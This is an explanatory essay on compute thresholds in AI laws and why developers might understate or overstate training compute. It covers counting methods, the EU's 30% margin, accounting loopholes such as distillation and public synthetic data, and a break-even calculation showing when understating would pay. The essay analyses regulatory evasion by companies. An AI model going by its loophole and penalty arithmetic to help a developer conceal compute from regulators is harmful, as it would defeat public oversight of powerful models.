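# Why AI developers might understate or overstate training compute near regulatory thresholds

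## The thresholds, and who supplies the figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and South Korea have written fixed amounts of training compute, called thresholds, into their rules on AI. Once a model's training passes a threshold, the developer takes on duties, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft or reporting serious incidents. The developer itself works out whether its model has passed the threshold.

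That arrangement gives some developers a reason to understate their training compute, or report less than they believe they used. Others may prefer to overstate it to impress investors or customers. No false report under any of these laws has been publicly proven, and a motive to misreport is not evidence that a company has done so.

### What the number measures

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, which is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow car can cover a long distance given enough time, and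 a modest set of chips can likewise reach a large total.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed throughout, which doesn't happen in real training runs.

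Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, based on a rental price they call optimistic. Staff and earlier experiments are extra. They also report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, going from 10^25 to 10^26 takes around 20 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest models in one year can cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

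### Why laws use it as a first filter

Lawmakers care about training compute because it gives some indication of a model's risk, which is much harder to measure. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it when it fails. Each of these links is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

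The great advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training a model. A developer about to spend millions on a training run has to plan how much compute it will need. Tests of what the model can do cost more and can't be run until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to identify models for closer examination, and the results of that examination to decide which precautions the developer must keep. Hooker, their main opponent on this point, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Better algorithms do let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler accept this but expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would leave time to adjust the threshold.

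Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. That is true of the compute actually used, but a developer can train at full size and report a smaller figure without losing any capability. The argument therefore works only if someone can check the figure. Heim and Koessler count this among the measure's strengths, since compute providers (the companies that rent out computing capacity) could confirm usage without seeing the model's design. But that doesn't mean anyone is required to check.

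### The thresholds side by side

The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the US government about current and planned training runs, describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

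The threshold of 10^26 operations has remained in use since the order ended. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which, as Pistillo and colleagues recount, combined that threshold with a requirement that the compute had cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53, enacted the following year, kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the cost condition with one on the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act and the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act use 10^26 as well. Illinois' SB 315 also has a compute threshold.

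| Law | Threshold | Who counts, and who receives the figure | Main duties above the threshold | Revenue condition | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer counts and notifies the European Commission | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
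| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer counts and reports to the federal government | Report training plans, security of the weights and red-teaming results | None | None set in the order itself | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer classifies itself; no duty to file the figure | Publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
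| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developer classifies itself | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents to the state | Over $500 million a year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Developer classifies itself and sends the results of its safety work to the science ministry | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a risk-management system | None | 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for defying a corrective order | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period on fines of at least a year |

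The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others and has no revenue condition, so a fairly small company can cross it with a training run costing some millions of dollars, and might be tempted to misstate its compute. In California and New York, a start-up can pass 10^26 and still avoid the heaviest duties because its revenue is too low, so it would gain little from a false compute figure.

The rules also differ in what a false report would look like. The EU requires a developer above the threshold to send the regulator a notification that includes evidence. Under SB 53, nobody collects the figure. A Californian developer that wrongly placed itself below the threshold would not publish what the law requires, and there might be no false statement on file.

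### What the EU requires above the line

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed procedure. The lower layer of its rules for AI models covers every "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video will usually count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Its developer ("provider" in the Act) must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

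The upper layer starts at 10^25. Above that figure the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition: a risk specific to such capabilities that can spread at scale and affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The classification adds four duties:

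- The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model or from its use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.
- It must protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

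Open-source developers also stand to lose an exemption if they cross the threshold. Below it, they can be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from preparing it for companies that build on the model.

A developer whose model meets the condition must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The developer sends the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND, and has to include the information needed to show that the model qualifies. The developer may also argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

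The second starting point means that the first figure to reach the Commission may be a forecast. Developers plan large runs in advance and can know that a model will pass 10^25 well before it does. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the duty to notify should begin when the developer commits resources to pre-training, the main training run. They also asked for more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. Until that is clearer, the Commission can't tell from the date alone whether a developer that notified late was concealing its plans or hadn't settled them.

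Only developers who conclude that they are above the threshold notify the Commission, so one whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends nothing. Most developers of general-purpose models must still record in their technical documentation the computational resources they used, but the AI Office sees that document only if it asks.

### The fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The amendments to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

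The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the grounds for a fine. One is breaking the relevant rules of the Act, which would include failing to notify. Another is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but this appears in the same clause as the Commission's formal requests for information, and it is debatable whether it also covers a false figure that a developer volunteers in a notification. In every case the breach must be intentional or negligent, so a developer who miscounts through carelessness can be fined, but an honest and careful estimate that turns out wrong should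 be safe. The maximum fine is the same for hiding a model as for notifying the Commission about it and then neglecting its safety tests. The fines would differ only according to the seriousness and length of the breach, which the Commission must weigh.

A fine may not be the worst outcome, because the AI Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these powers as meant for cases where technical discussions with developers, the first tool, are not enough.

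### Whether 10^25 will stay

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. It had not done so by 27 July 2026. The consolidated text on its *Article 51* page still has 10^25, with no mark of amendment.

France and Germany wanted the EU to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold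 a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

It's also unclear whether the thresholds will rise or fall. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering them, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. They also see a case for raising them if models near the line turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper chips bring ever smaller companies under the rules. If an increase seemed likely, a developer slightly above 10^25 would have less reason to understate its compute, because the duties it might want to avoid could lapse anyway, while the false figure would remain on the record.

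### The developer counts first

Under every law in the table, the developer first estimates the training compute. This is practical because the developer knows the size of the model, the amount of data and the hours its chips ran, and it already needed an estimate to budget for the run. A regulator would have to ask the developer for most of that information.

The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model that nobody notified it about. But the Commission must first learn of the model and the risks it poses, and the most direct evidence of the model's training compute is in the records of the company that decided not to notify.

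## How compute is counted, and where an honest estimate ends

A developer has to calculate its training compute from other quantities, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran, and some of those quantities are themselves estimates. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains two methods for this calculation and a list of what to include. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

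### Two ways of calculating the total

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. N × L is 200,000 × 3,600 chip-seconds, H is about 300 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes that U is 50%, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

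A developer can take N and L from its records and H from the chip's data sheet, but U is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. It is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. A developer can also get H wrong. A chip's peak speed is typically twice as high for numbers stored in 8 bits as for numbers stored in 16, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed would get half the true total. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

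The architecture-based method starts from the model. For large dense language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. If the developer trains on the same text several times, each pass adds to D. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Erben and colleagues explain that processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

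Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for any one token. Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters, because the others add no compute. A model with 600 billion parameters that activates 50 billion per token needs a twelfth of the compute that the formula would give for its full size. An outsider who knew only the full size could overestimate the compute twelvefold, even if no one had lied.

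The short formula leaves out some operations, such as the extra ones that long texts require, but usually not many. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The hardware-based and architecture-based methods differ more, by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. Developers know more about their models than they publish, so the two methods should give them closer results.

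Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both figures, with the threshold applying to their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission instead lets developers choose either method, or another one. If a developer got 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP with one method and 1.26 × 10^25 with the other, its figure under the proposal would be about 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Under the Commission's rule, the developer would have to decide which figure it believes.

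Reporting both would also leave some mistakes undetected. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens the chips process per second, as a fraction of the most they could process given the size of the model. A developer that calculates it this way is setting U = 6PD / (N × L × H). If it then puts that U into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out and the answer is 6PD again, so the two methods agree even if P is wrong. The comparison is a check only if the developer measures utilisation some other way, for example from logs of the chips' activity.

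### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission uses a wide count known as cumulative training compute. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines cover these cases:

| Activity | Included? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Both change the model's parameters directly |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | Yes | Includes samples that the developer threw away |
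| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes | Covers merging models and starting from an existing model |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | It may look the same as any other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
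| Training the parent model in distillation | No | In distillation, a model learns to imitate another, often larger, "parent" |
| Training reward models | No | A reward model scores another model's answers during training |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | The chips discard intermediate results and work them out again |

Developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model produced. Erben and colleagues would have left it out because a developer can reuse the data for other models, just like text written by people, and because an auditor will struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. But the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the law, list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission included this compute unless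 the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

The Commission was also stricter about models built from other models. Suppose a developer combines ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that developers might use this rule to hide compute. The Commission would add up all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

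### A model close to the threshold

A hypothetical sparse model with 50 billion active parameters is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training uses 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer uses another 6 × 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which covers fine-tuning and any other training after the main run, and 9 × 10^23 on generating synthetic data that it keeps private. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

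The developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, because the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main run. If this developer had planned the post-training and the synthetic data from the beginning, its first estimate would have been 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notification period would have started then. If it decided on them later, the period started later too. A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, even after the model is on the market.

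Small changes in the inputs can move this model across the threshold. Suppose the developer pre-trains it for 27 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 39% utilisation, pre-training takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. At 44%, pre-training alone would exceed the 10^25 threshold. At 34%, the total including post-training and synthetic data would be 9.3 × 10^24, which is below it. A developer that has never used this cluster could easily misjudge utilisation by five percentage points in its forecast.

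### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts that estimates can't be exact, especially before training has finished. A developer may use any method as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports.

The 30% is a share of the reported figure, not the true one. If a developer reports R, the true figure should lie between 0.7R and 1.3R, so a true figure T is compatible with any report between T/1.3 and T/0.7. For the invented model, with a true total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, compatible reports range from about 8.1 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or from 23% below the true total to 43% above it.

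A model that used almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could have an estimate just under the 10^25 threshold that was still within the margin, and its developer would not notify anyone. A model that used only a little over 7 × 10^24 FLOP could have an estimate above the threshold. The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which fits within the margin only if the developer reports the higher figure and the lower one is right. The true figure is then about 29% below the reported one, just within the margin. If the developer reports the lower figure and the higher one is right, the true figure is 40% above the reported one, which is outside the margin.

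The margin limits how far off an honest estimate may be, and doesn't allow a developer to pick the low end of the range. A developer that believes its model used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP has to report that figure, rounded to 1.1 × 10^25 because the Commission asks for two significant figures. It can't report 8.1 × 10^24 instead, even though that is also within the margin. The developer has to notify the Commission as soon as its best estimate is over 10^25, so the margin doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

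"Best judgement" refers to what the developer thinks, which nobody else can see directly. Developers must document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainty in the result, which gives the AI Office something to examine. But a developer whose honest range runs from 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 can probably find respectable reasons for a best estimate on either side of the threshold.

### Five things that can look like misreporting

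Suppose the developer of the invented model never notifies the Commission, or does so months after release. There are at least five possible explanations for what people might call misreporting, and some of them are legal.

| Explanation | How it could happen with the invented model | Lawful in the EU? | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The developer forecasts 34% utilisation, estimates 9.3 × 10^24 and actually reaches 39% | Yes, if it took care and notifies once it knows | Only by seeing the forecast and the reasons for it |
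| Favourable counting | It publishes its synthetic data and leaves out the compute that produced it, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 | Yes, if it follows the rules and believes the result | Yes, if the developer explains its method |
| Actually training with less | It stops pre-training at 26 trillion tokens, for a total of 9.3 × 10^24 | Yes | Only with good evidence of the compute used |
| Late notification | It plans for 1.05 × 10^25 from the start but notifies after release | No | The Commission sees the date, but needs the plans to know when the duty began |
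| False figure | It believes the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and writes down 9.3 × 10^24 | No | Only with evidence of what it believed or a reliable second record |

The honest error, the smaller training run and the false figure all produce the same number, 9.3 × 10^24, and the true totals differ by only 13%. Outsiders usually have to guess some of the inputs, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods' results could then differ by up to a factor of two. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a public estimate of that quality which of the three happened.

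Once training is over, the developer has logs that show the actual utilisation. When it learns that the total is above 10^25, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and after that its silence breaks the law. An honest forecasting error can therefore excuse a missing notification during the training run, but hardly a year after release. A developer that avoids looking at its logs can't rely on this excuse either, because the Commission expects it to monitor its compute and can fine it for negligence.

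Favourable counting is harder to judge. Under the guidelines, a developer can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data once the data is public, so publishing the dataset to get under the threshold appears to be allowed, though it also gives competitors the data. If the developer instead kept the data private, used a tenth of the samples it generated and counted only those, its total would fall to 9.7 × 10^24, but under the guidelines the discarded samples clearly count too. The developer could argue in court that the Commission had misread the Act, but until it won, the Commission would treat the missing notification as a breach. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind gives developers a reason to design their training around it.

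Whether a favourable figure is an honest estimate or a false one depends on whether the developer believes it. Two developers with identical models could both report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, one because it considers its method sound and the other because it tried several methods until one gave a number below 10^25. Only the first has used its best judgement. Any evidence of the difference would be in drafts, emails and rejected calculations.

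Training with less compute isn't misreporting, even when the developer does it to avoid the rules, because the reported figure is true. A developer that notifies late can also report an accurate figure, but it has missed the deadline. Under the guidelines, the two weeks can start as soon as the developer can reasonably foresee that it is likely to pass the threshold. Inferring from limited public information, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically have enough certainty roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

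A developer with a false compute figure below the threshold sends the Commission nothing, so the Commission would first pursue the developer for failing to notify.

### Narrowing the choice

Tighter accounting rules would leave less room for favourable counting. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for writing them:

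1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spent on the project.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got from others for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available.
5. Require an itemised report, which an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that passing either one triggers the duties.
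7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

The first principle is the most demanding, and it conflicts with the Commission's list. Developers often train several versions of a model and release the best one. Casper and colleagues would count the rejected versions, because trying them was part of producing the final model. They would also count the parent model's compute in distillation, which they say was missing from the low published cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They worry that developers will move work into activities the rules exempt. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending that developers leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. The Commission later exempted repeated calculations and failed experiments.

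There is a reasonable case against counting everything. Erben and colleagues compare discarded experiments to earlier research, which improves the whole field and doesn't belong to any one model. Counting them would also give two identical models different totals if one developer had made more mistakes, which would make the total a worse guide to what a model can do. This objection is much weaker for parent models. A student model's abilities come partly from its parent, so leaving out the parent's training omits compute that contributed to those abilities. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain, such as basic research that a developer later uses in several models.

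Casper and colleagues also noticed a loophole in exempting open resources. A developer could publish a half-finished model, then build on it without counting the compute already used to train it. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began. The Commission prevents this for model weights by requiring developers to include the training behind any weights they build on, but it has no similar safeguard for synthetic data.

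The safety exemption would be harder to apply. It would cover fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, for instance, whereas the Commission counts all fine-tuning and exempts only diagnostic work such as red-teaming. Casper and colleagues do not want to discourage developers from making their models safer. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques can also improve a model's capabilities, and a developer could label ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require developers to justify each exemption in the itemised report.

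That report is probably the most useful of the seven ideas for telling an honest estimate from a convenient one, because the developer would have to write down each choice before anyone disputed it. The EU's notification already includes the total and a description of the method, but a developer that counts favourably and gets 9.6 × 10^24 doesn't send one. An itemised report would help in such cases only if developers somewhat below the threshold also had to submit one.

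### Compute that escapes the count

Even a complete and honest count may be a weaker guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues this in an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, which develops large models and so has an interest in the rules. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Since then developers have come to rely on other methods, and the usual count misses some of them.

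The Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models and the parent models from which smaller models are distilled. Distillation is the clearest example of this omission. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of its parent, BERT, while its own training took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI also points to the smaller Llama 4 models, which Meta distilled from a much larger one called Behemoth. Reward models can also take a lot of compute, because a developer may need millions of sample answers to build one.

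Unlike Biden's executive order, the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is private. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer that buys data from another company's model can't see how many parameters were active or which chips were used, so it has to estimate the compute. Casper and colleagues suggest doing this from the price paid and the market rate for compute.

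Developers must count the compute used for reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, but a small amount can greatly improve performance. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was probably built on it. o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and its extra training likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so the compute is Epoch AI's guess, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. This training would add little to a total that counts every operation equally.

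A developer could combine these methods without breaking any rule. It could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use and release a student whose own total was 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's figure would be true but would mislead a regulator about the model's capabilities far more than the 13% understatement in the earlier example.

Differences between counts also complicate comparisons with outside estimates. Epoch AI's estimates include compute for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data. Even with perfect information, Epoch AI would arrive at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the invented model, while the correct figure under the EU's rules is 1.05 × 10^25.

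## Who gains by reporting less

A developer gains from understating its training compute only if four things are true at once:

1. The duties would cost it more than the penalty it can expect for avoiding them.
2. The true figure is close enough to the threshold for a lower one to be believable.
3. The regulator wouldn't classify the model anyway.
4. The employees who know the true figure stay silent.

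The EU is the best place to test these premises, because its threshold is the lowest and a small company can cross it.

### What the duties cost

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, gives one of the few published estimates of compliance costs in euros. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, it estimates a cost of about €1 million, or 0.42% of the €234 million needed to build the model. Nearly half of that €1 million would pay five extra staff to evaluate the model for four months. An outside evaluation would cost €138,000, and documentation and a quality management system would together cost €360,000.

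On the same assumptions, compliance costs about €0.8 million at 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million at 10^26, while the investment grows from €61 million to €2 billion. Because the cost is nearly fixed, it takes the largest share of the budget from the developers with the least to spend.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The Future Society used a draft from the European Parliament because it was the most demanding version under negotiation, and it assumed San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two to three times those in the EU. Both choices raise the estimate. But the memo leaves out the cost of protecting the model and its hardware and of reporting serious incidents, both of which the final Act requires. It also assumes evaluation takes a few months, whereas the European Commission expects developers to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life. The Future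 Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had an interest in showing that they would be cheap to follow.

The percentages also depend on the assumption that the developer buys its chips. Renting them costs much less. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate for 10^25 FLOP of compute was about $7 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing Epoch AI, puts the cost of training at tens of millions of euros. An extra €1 million is about 3% of a €30 million budget and about 14% of a €7 million one. The Future Society calls the extra cost negligible, but it might matter to a start-up that rents its chips.

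Official estimates may be too low as well. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at a Californian privacy law and a federal reporting rule for AI developers. Its author asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their estimates were consistently much higher than the official ones. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest the official figures leave things out.

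A developer that underreports its training compute saves only the money it would have spent solely to comply with the rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares what leading AI companies already do with a draft of the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply. A company that would test its models for dangerous abilities anyway saves little by hiding one from the Commission. The Commission also lets developers set up some safeguards once and apply them to all their models, so a company saves less if it already has a model above the threshold, and the motive to underreport is strongest the first time a developer crosses it.

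Delay could cost a developer more than any of this. If a four-month evaluation delays a release by four months, the developer loses that time to its competitors. If it evaluates the model during training, it may lose hardly any. Either way, the saving from reporting less may shrink as compliance is automated. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will plausibly be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own.

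### The expected penalty

A developer that understates its compute saves the cost of the duties for certain but only risks the fine. If S is the saving, F the fine, and p the probability that the Commission discovers the understatement and fines the developer, then understating pays on average when:

S > p × F

The break-even probability is S / F. If the real probability is lower than that, the developer comes out ahead.

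One hypothetical company has a turnover of €100 million and would save €3 million by understating its compute. Since 3% of its turnover is only €3 million, its maximum fine is the fixed €15 million, and it breaks even if the chance of being fined is 3 / 15 = 20%. A second hypothetical company has a turnover of €20 billion and would save €30 million. Its maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or €600 million, so it breaks even at 5%. At a 10% chance of being fined, understating would be profitable for the smaller company but not for the larger one.

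These results assume the maximum fine. The Commission's power to fine developers is too new for anyone to know what a typical fine will be, and a developer that has followed the code of practice may get a smaller one. The table shows what happens to the same two companies if fines are lower, and if they also lose customers or access to the EU market when they are discovered. All the figures are invented except the legal maximums.

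| Consequence of discovery | Break-even for the smaller company | Break-even for the larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine (€15 million; €600 million) | 20% | 5% |
| A third of the maximum | 60% | 15% |
| A tenth of the maximum | Pays even if discovery is certain | 50% |
| Maximum fine plus other losses (€30 million; €1 billion) | 7% | 2% |
| A tenth of the maximum plus the same other losses | 10% | 3% |

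If the fine is a tenth of the maximum and the smaller company loses nothing else, it would pay €1.5 million after saving €3 million, so it would gain even if the Commission caught it every time. When losses of reputation and market access are included, cutting the fine by 90% raises the company's break-even chance of being caught only from 7% to 10%. Those losses may therefore deter developers more than the fine does, at least if developers expect the Commission to use its power to have a model withdrawn. If they expect only a warning, those losses would be smaller too.

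The formula also assumes that a developer keeps its saving after the Commission catches it. In practice, the developer would probably have to start complying, and under the guidelines its duties begin when the model crosses the threshold. If the developer ends up paying the full cost, the break-even probability becomes S / (S + F), which is about 17% for the smaller company and just under 5% for the larger one. The change is modest, and some of the avoided work, such as evaluating the model before release, can't be done afterwards.

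Attitudes to risk matter more. A €15 million fine is 15% of the smaller company's turnover and could bankrupt it, but it is only 3% of the larger company's turnover. The owners of a small company might refuse to underreport even if they would profit on average, because they couldn't afford the fine. But a start-up about to run out of money may care little about a fine it would face in three years.

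Finally, p is the probability that the Commission discovers the true figure and then shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. If each step had a 40% chance of success, p would be 16%, and the smaller company would be just inside the range where understating pays.

### Distance from the threshold

A developer can hide that it has crossed a threshold only if the lower figure it reports is believable. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold. To fall below that threshold, xAI would have to report less than 2% of the estimate, and no disagreement about utilisation or synthetic data could explain such a gap.

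By contrast, the developer of the invented model from earlier, with a true total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to hide only about 5% of the compute. At 1.3 × 10^25, a developer would have to hide 23%, which is about as large as the error the Commission allows in an honest estimate. At 2 × 10^25, it would have to hide half. An outside estimate might still miss this, but it would be clear from the developer's own logs.

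The motive therefore matters mainly for models between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and most of all for those below 1.3 × 10^25. Developers may not stay in this range for long. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report, a developer could go from just above the threshold to double it in half a year. A false figure would then be much harder to defend.

### How many models will be near the line

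Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold. They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models and projected that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of that compute to training released models, then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with varied assumptions. When they applied the same method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within the forecast's 90% intervals.

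The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last column is the difference between the two medians, so it is approximate.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 23 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 38 |
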